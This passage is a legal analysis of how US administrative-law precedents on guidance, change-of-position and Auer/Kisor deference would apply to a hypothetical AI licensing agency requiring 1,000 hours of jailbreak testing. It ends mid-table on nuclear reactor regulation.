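The closest precedent for an AI evaluation threshold is the D.C. Circuit's *McLouth Steel Products Corporation v. Thomas* (1988). EPA lists certain industrial wastes as hazardous, and a company can petition to have its own waste taken off the list. McLouth petitioned in 1981 for the sludge from its furnaces. EPA used a groundwater model to predict the concentration of each toxic substance at a nearby well, based on the amount of waste and the concentration in the liquid that seeped out of it. EPA then compared each prediction with a health limit. The model used "reasonable worst case" assumptions and did not account for conditions at the actual dump. In November 1986 EPA denied the petition because the predicted levels of lead and cadmium were too high.

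EPA argued that the model was only a policy, one of many tools it used. In the notice introducing the model, EPA had written that the results were "not necessarily the sole basis" for a decision. Judge Stephen Williams gave more weight to what the agency did afterwards. In McLouth's case, EPA wrote that wastes "must also pass" the model and that it generally no longer entertained comments on the model. When another steelmaker, LTV, complained that the model miscalculated how far groundwater dilutes large volumes of waste, EPA refused to consider the objection.

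To show that it had kept an open mind, EPA also cited four decisions, out of about 100, in which it had rejected the model's prediction. In three of them, the data entered were faulty. In the fourth, EPA had approved the petition on condition that the company run each batch of waste through the model. Williams reasoned that if a rule is "If A, then B", an agency does not show an open mind by declining to find B when A is untrue. The model covered only six of the eleven factors EPA had to consider, but this did not help EPA's case because it treated the model as conclusive on those six.

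EPA had invited comments on the model, but in a notice about six other companies' petitions, and the notice's summary never mentioned the model. The court found that notice inadequate. EPA had also answered most of McLouth's criticisms, but the court thought this insufficient because the agency had already made up its mind. The court sent the petition back and told EPA it could keep using the model as a policy if it stayed open to challenges to the model itself and to its use in each case.

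An AI threshold works similarly, because it turns a measurement into a conclusion about safety through assumptions that an applicant may dispute. Suppose the agency announces that any model scoring above 50 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting needs extra safeguards against biological weapons. A developer might object that its model scored 60 percent only because the questions had leaked into its training data. EPA was willing to hear disputes of that kind, about the input. The developer might also argue that the score does not predict whether a novice could make anything dangerous with the model's help. To keep its threshold a policy, the agency would have to hear that argument too, whenever a developer raised it with evidence.

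In *McLouth*, EPA decided these petitions in the form of rulemakings, whereas an AI license decision is an adjudication. An AI agency could therefore argue that *Chenery* allows it to develop a standard in individual cases and that the guidance merely gave notice of what it would do in them. Courts now disagree about how far an agency can rely on that argument.

### Defending a policy after 28 years

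*Bechtel v. FCC*, a license case, shows what defending a policy afresh can involve. Susan Bechtel applied to run an FM radio station in Delaware. The FCC chose among competing applicants under a 1965 policy statement that favored owners who would work at their own stations. This put Bechtel at a disadvantage because she planned to hire a professional manager. She argued that the preference made no sense, and the FCC answered by citing its policy.

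In 1992 the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because an agency that relies on a policy statement has to respond when an applicant challenges the policy. The FCC then gave its reasons, which the court found inadequate in 1993. After 28 years the FCC had no evidence that stations run by their owners served listeners better, and it did not hold winning applicants to their promises for long. One losing applicant's challenge had ended a policy that governed broadcast licensing across the country, and Congress later replaced these contests with auctions.

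The AI agency could defend the 1,000-hour threshold in its first few cases with its trial results and a reasonable prediction. After five years, a court would expect it to know whether licensed models that survived 1,000 hours had held up better after release than models that survived 600. The agency would need to collect that evidence from the start, for example by requiring licensees to report jailbreaks.

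### Guidance and mass denials for flavored e-cigarettes

The most important recent dispute over guidance in a licensing program concerns flavored e-cigarettes. Under a 2009 statute, a company needs FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product. FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", a standard about as open-ended as "reasonable assurance". It has to weigh the chance that smokers will quit against the chance that nonsmokers will start. In 2016 FDA brought e-cigarettes under the statute, which made most of those already on sale illegal, but it held off enforcement while companies applied. A court later set September 9, 2020, as the application deadline.

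Meanwhile FDA gave a great deal of advice, which the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C.* (2025) describes in detail. In slides for a 2018 public meeting, officials wrote that FDA would not require specific studies. In guidance the next year, FDA said companies could use alternatives to long-term studies, including literature reviews, although it called the reviews "less robust". It recommended comparisons with other tobacco products but left companies some choice about which ones. In a 2019 proposed rule, it described a company's marketing plan, including its measures to keep products away from minors, as critical to the review.

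More than 500 companies applied to sell more than 6.5 million products. In July 2021, FDA staff wrote in an internal memorandum that an application would have a "fatal flaw" if it lacked a randomized trial or a study that followed the same users over time. A second memorandum, on August 17, allowed for other strong evidence, but FDA withdrew it eight days later. FDA then began to deny applications in bulk. It estimates that the first wave covered 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products. Its main reason was that companies had not shown that dessert, candy and fruit flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco flavors did. "For the sake of efficiency", it did not evaluate the marketing plans. FDA issued the final rule on applications in October 2021, after these denials.

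Two makers of flavored liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, challenged their denials in the Fifth Circuit. In January 2024, the full court ruled for them in *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA* (2024) and accused FDA of a "surprise switcheroo". The Fifth Circuit (2024) later repeated the full court's finding that FDA had never given fair notice that companies needed robust studies of flavored products.

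### When an agency has changed its position

The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in April 2025. Justice Samuel Alito analyzed the case under the change-in-position doctrine, in which a court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the agency must have shown that it knew it was changing course and given good reasons for the new policy. It need not prove that the new policy is better, but it must consider serious reliance on the old one.

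In two earlier cases, the outcome depended on whether the agency had explained its change in position. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the FCC had stopped tolerating isolated swear words on television. It acknowledged and explained the change, and it won. In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Labor Department had abandoned, with almost no explanation, its decades-old view that car dealers did not owe service advisers overtime. The Court refused to defer to the new view.

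Alito concluded that FDA had not changed its position on evidence, because the agency had never laid down a clear test. It had always warned that companies without controlled studies would need other rigorous evidence. Triton and Vapetasia had submitted a literature review that found too little evidence to tell whether flavors help people quit. FDA had never specifically told companies to compare sweet flavors with tobacco flavors, but Alito thought the comparison followed naturally from its advice about comparisons and its worry about young people. FDA stated that it had not relied on the "fatal flaw" memorandum, and the Court presumed that officials had acted properly.

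The decision gives the AI agency a reason to keep its guidance vague. If the agency published only that developers should test "rigorously", it could demand 1,000 hours of testing from developer A without contradicting itself. If it published that 600 hours would ordinarily be enough, it would have to acknowledge and explain the higher demand. Even that is not certain, because the Court only assumed that the change-in-position doctrine covers nonbinding guidance, which neither side had disputed. Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, a commentary for lawyers who deal with FDA, notes that each modern FDA guidance document says it creates no binding rights, and expects later cases to explore how that affects the doctrine. A court would probably still protect a developer that spent months on tests the agency had recommended. It would be less sympathetic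 to one that merely expected lenient enforcement, since Alito held that such a belief is not serious reliance.

FDA did not contest the finding that it had changed its position on marketing plans, but argued that the error was harmless because it had later read similar plans from other companies and denied their applications too. The Fifth Circuit had treated such an error as harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result. The Supreme Court found that test too strict, but it also doubted FDA's looser test, because the 1943 *Chenery* ruling bars courts from making an agency's decision for it. It sent the question back to the Fifth Circuit, which does not appear to have published a ruling in the case since.

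### Two courts disagree about whether FDA needed a rule

Triton and Vapetasia had also suggested that FDA could impose its comparison requirement only by notice-and-comment rule. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question, because it had not agreed to hear it and the parties had barely argued it. In August 2026 two appeals courts, ruling nine days apart, gave opposite answers.

The Ninth Circuit's *Drip More LLC v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) came first. Drip More had applied to sell 64 e-liquids under the Candy King brand, with flavors such as Peachy Rings. The court held that neither the tobacco statute nor the APA required FDA to issue a rule before denying the applications for lack of comparative evidence. It followed earlier decisions that had read the statute's text to authorize the comparison. It also held that any error in ignoring the marketing plan was harmless.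 The Supreme Court had sent the harmless-error question back to the Fifth Circuit in Triton's case.

In the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), the companies won. Judge Jerry Smith held that the comparison requirement was a substantive (legislative) rule because it bound FDA to one course of action and applied to an unlimited class of future applicants. The court vacated the denials and told FDA to rethink the requirement, adopt it again after notice and comment, or use other appropriate proceedings.

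Continuum of Risk's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* (2026), a blog post by the law firm that represented the companies, describes the court's reasons. The judges inferred that FDA's reviewers had no discretion, based on the internal memoranda, the scale of the denials and the consistent refusal of applications without comparative evidence. They also rejected FDA's reliance on *Chenery*, because the problem was not unforeseen, FDA did not lack experience, and the question was not too varied for a general rule. Murphy's opinion in *Chenery* had not required agencies to prove any of those things, but the panel came close to treating them as conditions for deciding case by case.

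Two months earlier, the same court had rejected a related claim in *VDX Distro v. FDA*. The companies argued that the comparison requirement was a "tobacco product standard", for which the tobacco statute has a special procedure. According to the FDA Law Blog, the court disagreed because the requirement was "a balancing test, not a ban". The two rulings interpret different statutes, so they could both be right, but a real balancing test seems to require some discretion from reviewers.

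The record in *NicQuid* partly supports each side. FDA had authorized six menthol e-cigarettes, which might suggest flexibility. But it did so because those applicants had shown a benefit over their own tobacco-flavored products, and under the reasoning in *McLouth*, an agency does not show that it has an open mind by approving applicants who pass its test. On the other hand, FDA told NicQuid that it would have accepted other reliable evidence of a benefit over tobacco flavors, and it considered the company's sales restrictions before rejecting them.

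*NicQuid* goes further than *Brown-Forman*, in which the Sixth Circuit objected that the Labor Board had not needed its new standard to decide the case. In *NicQuid*, FDA needed its requirement to decide every application and still lost. An AI agency could therefore satisfy the Sixth Circuit by tying a 1,000-hour requirement to A's application, then lose in the Fifth Circuit if it demanded 1,000 hours from every applicant.

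The 1,000-hour test would be more vulnerable than FDA's requirement in one way, because no particular number of hours follows from "reasonable assurance". FDA's demand for comparisons follows fairly easily from the statute, since the Supreme Court had described the public health standard as "inherently comparative". The AI agency would have a better excuse for proceeding case by case, because it would have reviewed only a few models, while FDA had received millions of applications. But although the agency might have only five applicants, it would expect later ones to meet the same test.

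NicQuid's main place of business is outside the Fifth Circuit, but the court accepted its petition, which a retailer had joined. If an AI statute let "any person adversely affected" by a license denial sue, as the tobacco statute does, a developer might be able to file in the same court by having a Texas customer join its petition.

### What the executive branch allows

Presidents also limit how agencies use guidance, and the limits change with the administration. In October 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to publish their guidance in searchable databases, and a companion order barred them from using guidance to impose new standards of conduct on the public. President Biden revoked both orders on his first day in office in 2021. Trump revoked Biden's order the day he returned to office in January 2025, which left some doubt about whether the 2019 orders were back in effect. The next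 month, Attorney General Pam Bondi restored a 2017 Justice Department policy against issuing guidance that creates binding obligations.

Other requirements apply across most of the executive branch. A 2007 bulletin from the White House budget office tells agencies to take comments on guidance with very large economic effects, and not to use words such as "must" in significant guidance except when describing an existing legal duty. The January 2025 order on repealing ten rules for each new one counts guidance documents as rules, so the AI agency could not avoid that order by issuing guidance instead, unless the national security exemption applied. A February 2025 order requires officials to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general. If the attorney general read "reasonable assurance" to exclude the risk of theft, the agency could not publish guidance that included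 that risk.

These orders typically state that they create no rights enforceable in court, so A could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the agency had violated an order. A could complain to the White House, which might be quicker than suing.

Congress could give the agency a more stable arrangement, as it did for FDA in 1997. Under that law, FDA's guidance does not bind the public, but its employees may depart from it only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise lets applicants propose alternatives to the methods in its regulatory guides. A law like FDA's would stop a junior reviewer from inventing a 3,000-hour demand while leaving A free to argue for something else.

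### Developer A offers 600 hours and a monitor

Suppose the agency states in guidance that it will ordinarily accept 1,000 clean hours. Developer A submits 600 clean hours and a safeguard not covered in the guidance, an automated system that monitors conversations and cuts off a user who appears to have found a jailbreak.

A can make a quantitative case. Under the simple model used earlier, 600 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out a rate of one per 200 hours about as firmly as 1,000 such hours rule out one per 334. If A's monitor stops 40 percent of successful jailbreaks before the user gets any real help, a rate of one jailbreak per 200 hours becomes one harmful jailbreak per 333 hours. A would then have shown almost exactly what the guidance calls for.

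The agency may accept this and grant the license without a waiver, because the guidance never bound Developer A. It should explain in the order why the monitor makes up for the missing 400 hours, since Developer B will want the same treatment.

The agency may also refuse, or ask for 400 more hours, if it has reasons that don't depend on the guidance. For instance, it could question the 40 percent because A measured it with jailbreaks that the monitor's designers had already seen. It could also note that two of the four models in its own trials broke only after 800 and 950 hours, so both would have passed a 600-hour test. It should put those results in the record and let A respond, perhaps by showing that neither model had a monitor. The agency could not just write that A "did not meet the 1,000-hour requirement", or tell A that the time for debating the number had passed.

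Once the agency has rejected 600 hours in a reasoned order, it can cite that order to the next applicant as precedent. The order carries more weight than the guidance because the agency had to defend the figure against an opponent. The agency would still have to answer a later developer that brought new evidence.

If A had instead completed all 1,000 hours and the agency then demanded 2,000, A would have the better argument, because the agency would have departed from its published position and A would have paid for tests in reliance on it. The agency could still insist on 2,000 if it admitted the change and gave a good reason, such as another model's recent failure after 1,500 hours. It would also have to consider what A had spent, and might license limited use while A finished the extra testing.

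How the staff work matters as much as what they write to A. A checklist with a box for 1,000 hours, or an instruction to stop reading when the box is empty, would be strong evidence that the guidance had become a rule. In *NicQuid*, FDA had to add two internal memoranda to the official record after first filing it, and the companies relied on both. A would look for similar documents. EPA had about 100 decisions to explain in *McLouth*, while an AI agency might have six, so a court would learn more from each. If the agency licensed even one developer on 600 hours and a good monitor, that license would be better evidence in its favor than a disclaimer.

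## When courts accept an agency's reading of its own rule

An agency may want a rule that binds applicants but that it can still adjust quickly, and general wording seems to offer both. Suppose the AI agency takes comments and adopts a rule that every licensed model must have "adequate safeguards against misuse", without specifying any hours of testing. Developer A applies with safeguards that have survived 600 hours of testing. The agency denies the license in a letter, saying it reads "adequate" to require that safeguards survive 1,000 hours of independent testing. No official had announced that reading before. When A sues, the court must decide how much weight to give the agency's reading.

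When a court accepts an agency's reading of its own rule, lawyers call this *Auer* deference or, since the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), *Kisor* deference. Deference changes the outcome only when the judges think another reading is better.

### From wartime prices to police overtime

The Supreme Court first described this deference in *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a dispute over emergency price controls. It wrote that when a regulation's meaning is in doubt, the agency's interpretation has "controlling weight unless it is plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". The Court cited no authority for this rule and did not need it to decide the case, because it had already concluded that the regulation's words clearly supported the government. It did not cite the rule again until 1965. After that, courts used it more and more, often without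 examining the regulation closely.

In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), police officers claimed overtime, which Labor Department regulations denied to certain salaried employees. Officers did not count as salaried if their pay was "subject to" reduction for poor performance, and the police manual allowed their pay to be docked for disciplinary offenses. Four appeals courts had considered such a manual enough, while two had wanted proof that employers actually docked pay. The Supreme Court asked the Labor Department for its view and accepted the answer in the department's brief, that a merely theoretical risk of losing pay did not count.

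Justice Antonin Scalia wrote *Auer* and later urged the Court to reconsider it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SCOTUS Case Sets Limits on Agency Deference* (2019), John Roberts and Samuel Alito also suggested reconsidering it in 2013, and Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch called *Auer* deference "constitutionally suspect" in 2018.

### The veteran's claim and a divided Court

James Kisor, a Marine veteran of the Vietnam War, applied for disability benefits in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) denied the claim because its psychiatrist found that he did not have post-traumatic stress disorder. In 2006 he reopened the claim with a new psychiatric report. The VA agreed that he had the disorder but paid benefits only from 2006, so about 24 years of payments were in dispute.

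A VA regulation allowed an earlier start date for benefits if the department found "relevant" service records it had not considered before. Kisor produced two, which confirmed that he had taken part in a battle called Operation Harvest Moon. A single judge on the VA's appeals board ruled that they were not relevant, because the VA had denied the claim for lack of a diagnosis and had never doubted his combat service. Kisor argued that a record could be relevant if it related to any requirement for benefits. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in veterans' cases, thought neither reading was unreasonable and deferred to the VA's.

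All nine justices voted to set that ruling aside, but they split five to four on whether to overrule *Auer*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion that kept it, and Roberts, by then Chief Justice, cast the fifth vote. He joined the parts of her opinion that relied on precedent and set the doctrine's limits, but not her argument that the doctrine was right, which therefore had only four votes.

Gorsuch wrote for the other side, with Thomas joining all of his opinion and Brett Kavanaugh and Alito joining much of it. He relied on the APA, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and "determine the meaning" of an agency's action. He argued that a judge who adopts a reading only because the agency prefers it has not determined the meaning. He added that deference gives an informal interpretation the effect of a new regulation, without notice and comment. He would have returned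 to *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), under which a court follows an agency's view only as far as its reasoning persuades. Kagan replied that the APA does not say how a court must determine a regulation's meaning, and that an agency can enforce only the regulation, never an interpretation by itself.

Gorsuch called the surviving doctrine "zombified". Roberts thought the two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because an interpretation that met Kagan's conditions would usually persuade a judge anyway.

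Kisor's own case supports Roberts's view. In 2020 the Federal Circuit decided that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning in the regulation, the VA's, so he lost again without the court deferring to the agency. He asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again in Carpenter, Hughes and colleagues' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), but the Court declined.

### Kisor's conditions and the denial letter

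Kagan listed several conditions that an agency must meet before a court defers to its reading. *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference*, a post in the Yale Journal on Regulation, counts five.

The first is that the regulation must be genuinely ambiguous. Before finding ambiguity, a judge must study the regulation's text, structure, history and purpose as if there were no agency interpretation to defer to. It is not enough that the text is dense or, as the Federal Circuit had reasoned, that both sides sound plausible.

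That work would settle some disputes about A's rule. Suppose the agency read "misuse" to cover thieves who steal a model and run it themselves. If another section of the rule dealt with theft, the rule's structure would suggest that "misuse" meant something else. The same tools would count against reading "adequate" as 1,000 hours. If the rule required developers to keep user logs for exactly 180 days, A could argue that the agency would have written a number for "adequate" if it had meant one. If the agency had proposed 1,000 hours and dropped the figure after comments, its reading would have almost no chance.

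Kavanaugh wrote that words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "feasible" give an agency policy discretion, and that courts should review how it uses that discretion under *State Farm*, the 1983 decision on reasoned explanations. "Adequate" is the same kind of word. A court that followed him would ask whether the agency had a good reason to find A's safeguards inadequate, rather than whether "adequate" means 1,000 hours.

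The second condition is that the reading must be reasonable, meaning it must fall within the range of meanings left open after the judge has used every interpretive tool. Kagan corrected courts that had treated the "plainly erroneous" formula as more generous to agencies. The AI agency could reasonably say that safeguards are not adequate if skilled testers can defeat them in a few days. It would have trouble deriving the exact figure of 1,000 from the rule, just as the Agriculture Department could not derive an eight-foot fence requirement from its regulation on animal enclosures. Kagan warned that deference must not let an agency create a new regulation "under the guise of interpreting" an old one.

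Gorsuch thought it made no difference that an agency had interpreted its rule in an individual case. Once an agency has made a rule by notice and comment, he wrote, it can amend the rule only in the same way, even if it calls the change an adjudication. *Chenery* lets the agency decide case by case what general words require, but if the rule had specified 600 hours, the agency could not raise the figure to 1,000 in a denial letter.

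The third condition is that the reading must be the agency's official position. The Court had earlier accepted staff memoranda that an agency published in the Federal Register. Lower courts had refused to rely on a speech by a mid-level official and on an informal memorandum about a telephone call between employees. The board that heard Kisor's case had about 100 members, who together decided roughly 80,000 cases a year. Members usually ruled alone, and their decisions set no precedent. The government's lawyer doubted that one member's ruling expressed the VA's considered view.

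The AI agency could easily avoid that problem, because it might make only six licensing decisions a year and its head could sign every one. But if a branch chief signed A's letter, and the agency told later applicants that such letters were not precedent, A could make the same argument the government's lawyer made about Kisor's board.

The fourth condition is that the reading must draw on the agency's expertise. Kagan thought this would often be true even of questions that sound ordinary. For example, whether airport security rules on liquids and gels cover a jar of truffle pâté depends partly on what a hijacker could do with the jar. Disputes about attorneys' fees or familiar terms of property law belong to judges. An AI agency's expertise plainly covers how long to test a model's safeguards. Courts would have less reason to defer if the agency read "misuse" to include copyright infringement,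 which is mostly a matter for courts.

Even an expert agency gets no *Auer* deference for its reading of a regulation that merely repeats the statute. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the attorney general tried to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted suicide law, relying on a federal regulation that required prescriptions to have a "legitimate medical purpose". The Court refused to defer because the regulation did little more than paraphrase the statute, and copying Congress's words gives an agency no special authority to interpret them.

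The AI statute in the example requires "reasonable assurance" that a model will not materially contribute to a catastrophe. The rule's phrase "adequate safeguards against misuse" adds a little, because it singles out safeguards and misuse. If Congress had written "adequate safeguards", the rule would copy the statute, and the court would treat the dispute as one about what the statute means.

The last condition is that the reading must be the agency's "fair and considered judgment". A court should not defer to an argument that lawyers invented to defend an earlier action, or to a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects.

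*Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012) is the best-known case of an agency surprising companies with a new reading of its rule. Drug companies had long treated the sales representatives who visited doctors as exempt from overtime, and the Labor Department had never objected until it argued in court briefs that the companies were wrong. The Court would not defer, because the new reading would have made companies liable for years of conduct without fair warning. It judged the department's view on its reasoning alone, found it unpersuasive and ruled for the company.

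A's letter meets half of this test. The agency reached its view while deciding the application, before anyone had sued, but A had no warning. A's loss is smaller than the one in *Christopher*, since it faces 400 more hours of testing and not a large bill for past conduct. A judge who cared about that difference could find the surprise tolerable.

Together, the conditions give A a good chance of persuading the court not to defer to the 1,000-hour reading. A could still lose if the agency explained in its letter why 600 hours left too much doubt about A's particular model, because the court could then uphold the denial as a reasonable judgment under a broad rule. If the agency wrote only that the rule requires 1,000 hours, the 1943 *Chenery* decision would bar the court from supplying that better reason itself. The agency would therefore do well to explain its judgment about A's evidence in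 the letter and not claim that the rule had always required 1,000 hours.

### The same reading in other documents

The agency could announce the 1,000-hour reading in other ways, and its chance of deference would change with each.

| Where the agency gives its reading | Official position | Fair and considered | Likely weight in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial letter to A | Yes, if the head signs or adopts it | Considered, but A had no warning | Little for the number itself |
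| Interpretation published before A's tests | Yes, unless the agency disclaims it | Yes | The best claim to deference, if 1,000 hours counts as a reading of the rule at all |
| Staff email to A | No | Doubtful | Only its power to persuade |
| Brief defending the denial in A's lawsuit | Doubtful | No, if the letter did not give the same reading | Almost none |
| Brief that a court requests in a lawsuit between other parties | Usually | Yes, unless it creates unfair surprise | Possible, as in *Auer* |

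Kagan expected her conditions to push agencies toward publishing interpretations "early and widely", and publishing the interpretation does give A time to run the extra hours. But the usual advice about guidance can lose an agency deference. Agencies often write that a document is not authoritative to show that it does not bind anyone. *Exelon Generation Co. v. Local 15*, which Kagan cited with approval, denied deference because the agency had disclaimed its regulatory guides in this way. The AI agency can hardly tell one court that its 1,000-hour interpretation is only advice and tell another that it should control what the rule means.

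A staff email would not earn deference, but it might help A. If the email said that 600 hours was enough, it could not bind the agency to that reading, but A could use it to show that the later demand for 1,000 hours was a surprise.

Courts generally do not defer to a reading that an agency first gives in a brief, and in A's own lawsuit the 1943 *Chenery* decision would be a further obstacle. *Auer* was an exception because the Labor Department was not a party and gave its reading only when the Court asked. A similar case could arise with AI. Suppose an attacker uses a jailbroken model against a hospital, the hospital sues the licensed developer, and the judge asks the agency whether a model with 600 clean hours had "adequate safeguards". The court might defer to the agency's answer on some point of interpretation. But if the answer would make the developer pay for having relied on a license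 the agency had granted, *Christopher* would be a strong reason not to defer.

### Whether deference rewards vague rules

The most familiar policy argument against *Auer* deference is that it encourages agencies to write vague rules. John Manning developed the argument at length in a 1996 law review article, and Scalia took it up in several opinions. Congress gives power away to an agency or a court when it writes a vague statute, whereas an agency that writes a vague rule gives itself power if courts must accept its interpretation.

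If the AI agency proposes a 1,000-hour requirement, it has to defend that figure during public comment and White House review. If it instead proposes "adequate safeguards", there is little to attack, and it can choose the number later, in a letter to one company, and ask the court to defer to that reading.

Kagan replied that there was almost no evidence that agencies write vague rules because of *Auer*. She quoted two law professors, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, who knew of no American regulation written that way. One of them had reviewed thousands of rules while working in government. She also thought that agencies had stronger reasons to be clear. They want people to comply, and regulated companies press them for precision. A vague rule is also more likely to lose in court, and a later administration can reinterpret it.

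Gorsuch answered that the agency's motive didn't matter, because even an accidental ambiguity gives the agency more power if courts defer, and removes the pressure to propose an amendment for public comment. Each side had four justices, and Roberts did not take a position on this point.

Kagan's evidence is weaker than it sounds, since officials would be unlikely to record that they had left a rule vague to gain deference. Her point about later administrations is much stronger. If an agency can interpret "adequate" as 1,000 hours in a letter this year, it can reinterpret it as 100 in a letter after the next election, without public comment. An agency that cared about the number would want it in the text of the rule, where *State Farm* would require a later administration to justify changing it.

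Overruling *Kisor* would not remove the temptation to write vague rules, however. The AI agency has a legitimate reason to avoid numbers, because testing methods change faster than it can amend a rule. And if Kavanaugh is right about open-ended words, "adequate" itself gives the agency discretion, which it would keep without *Auer*. Deference matters more for words like "misuse" or "independent", whose meaning a court could otherwise settle permanently.

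### Why Loper Bright left Kisor standing

*Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, which applied to agencies' readings of statutes. *Kisor* concerns their readings of their own regulations, and Roberts wrote in 2019 that the two questions were distinct. Lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent until the Court itself overrules it, so *Kisor* still binds them.

The reasoning of the two decisions is harder to reconcile. In *Loper Bright*, Roberts relied on the APA's instruction to courts to decide all relevant questions of law, as Gorsuch had in *Kisor*. He also rejected the presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve ambiguities in statutes, which is similar to the presumption about regulations that Kagan had used to defend *Auer*. A defender of *Kisor* can still say that an agency knows more about a text it wrote than about one Congress wrote, but that argument weakens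 as a rule ages, especially once its drafters have left.

After *Loper Bright*, courts still defer to an agency's choices where Congress gave it a choice to make. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, sets out the steps a court should follow. A judge first decides, without deference, whether the agency has any power over the subject, how far that power extends and whether the Constitution allows Congress to delegate it. The judge then reviews the agency's decision itself, which should survive if it is reasonable and reasonably explained. Bolinder thinks this last review should be very lenient, but he worries that a judge who reaches it too early will defer on a question of law without admitting it.

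If the agency denied A's license because someone could steal the model, a judge who made that mistake would ask only whether the agency's worries about theft were sensible. The agency would almost certainly win without the judge deciding whether Congress let it consider theft.

Agencies may try to get the more lenient review by describing a legal interpretation as the application of a statute to facts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026) describes a petition that asked the Supreme Court whether courts may defer to an agency for that reason when nobody disputes the facts. The case challenged an energy efficiency regulation. The government confessed error, and in June 2026 the Court sent the case back to the D.C. Circuit without answering the question.

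### What courts and petitioners have made of Kisor

Hammond and Walker (2025) found in *Stare Decisis and Administrability* that lower courts had struggled to apply *Kisor* consistently and seemed more likely to follow Kavanaugh's approach than Kagan's. That suggests many judges keep interpreting a rule until they find a best reading, and rarely reach the question of deference. An AI agency should not rely on such an unevenly applied doctrine when it writes its rules. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes such deference, described *Auer* as "perhaps on life support" in *Sixth Circuit Highlights Loper Bright's Impact on Other Deference Regimes* (January 2026).

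*Kisor* is now being tested in criminal sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for federal judges, which go through notice and comment and review by Congress. It also writes commentary on the guidelines, which goes through neither. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to follow the commentary unless it was inconsistent with the guideline, a standard it took from *Seminole Rock*. After *Kisor*, the appeals courts split over whether *Stinson* was still right. In August 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Poore v. United States*, a defendant asked the justices whether *Kisor* and *Loper Bright* limit deference to the commentary. In April 2026, the justices agreed to decide in *Beaird v. United States* (2026) whether *Stinson* is still correct.

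Kendrick Beaird pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. According to The Western Journal's *How 1 Single Gun Magazine Could Soon Lead SCOTUS to Upend How*, he had an unloaded pistol, and the judge increased his sentence because the commentary defined a "large capacity magazine" as one that holds more than 15 rounds. His complaint resembles Developer A's because the text containing the open phrase had to go through a public procedure, but the text containing the number did not.

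*NCLA to SCOTUS* (2026), a statement by the New Civil Liberties Alliance, which wants *Stinson* overruled, counts six appeals courts that still follow the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Who Gets the Last Word?* explains that these courts do so because *Kisor* concerned an executive agency and the majority never cited *Stinson*. Kagan did list *Stinson* among the decisions that had applied *Seminole Rock*, but in a part of her opinion that only four justices joined.

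The government agreed with Beaird that the Court should set aside the ruling against him (Sauer, Duva and colleagues, *Brief for the United States Supporting Vacatur*, 2026), so the justices appointed a lawyer to defend *Stinson*. The *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Beaird v. United States* asks for more than Beaird needed. It argues that *Auer* deference is not viable after *Loper Bright*, that the Court should overrule *Kisor*, and that *Skidmore* would still let judges learn from an agency's expertise.

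The justices heard the case on October 13, 2026, and some seemed reluctant to go that far. Bantz (2026) reported in *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* that some wondered whether ending deference would lead thousands of prisoners to seek new sentences. Buehler (2026) reported in *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* that Gorsuch had the opposite concern, that keeping it could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent rejection of deference. A decision should come by the summer of 2027.

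The effect on an AI agency depends on how the Court explains its ruling. If the Court replaced *Stinson* with the conditions in *Kisor*, it would confirm that those conditions are the law for agencies generally. If it held that the Sentencing Commission's commentary deserves no deference, it would be hard to justify giving more to an ordinary agency's interpretation. If it kept *Stinson* because the Commission is unusual, the AI agency would gain nothing.

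Congress could also settle the point by statute. Kagan noted that it can require courts to interpret regulations without deference, either in the APA or in a particular law. The licensing statute could do that and also expressly authorize the agency to define "adequate safeguards" by rule. A court would then decide for itself what the rule's words meant. If the agency had written 1,000 hours into the rule, the court would review that choice only for a reasoned explanation.

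## How nuclear and aviation regulators divide the work

The Atomic Energy Act sets a standard as open as "adequate safeguards". The government may license a reactor to operate only if it finds that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975, took this to mean "reasonable assurance" of protection, the phrase used in the hypothetical AI statute. The Supreme Court accepted that reading in 1961. The AEC and NRC have since put some of the detail into rules, some into guides and some into individual licenses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for aircraft, but it also writes criteria for a single company's product.

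### From "adequate protection" to a temperature limit

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must flood the core again before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, becomes brittle and shatters. The requirements for that emergency system come in several layers.

| Layer | Requirement for emergency cooling | Room for an applicant to do something else |
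|---|---|---|
| Statute | "Adequate protection" of the public | None |
| General Design Criterion 35, a rule | A system that provides "abundant emergency core cooling" | Only with an exemption |
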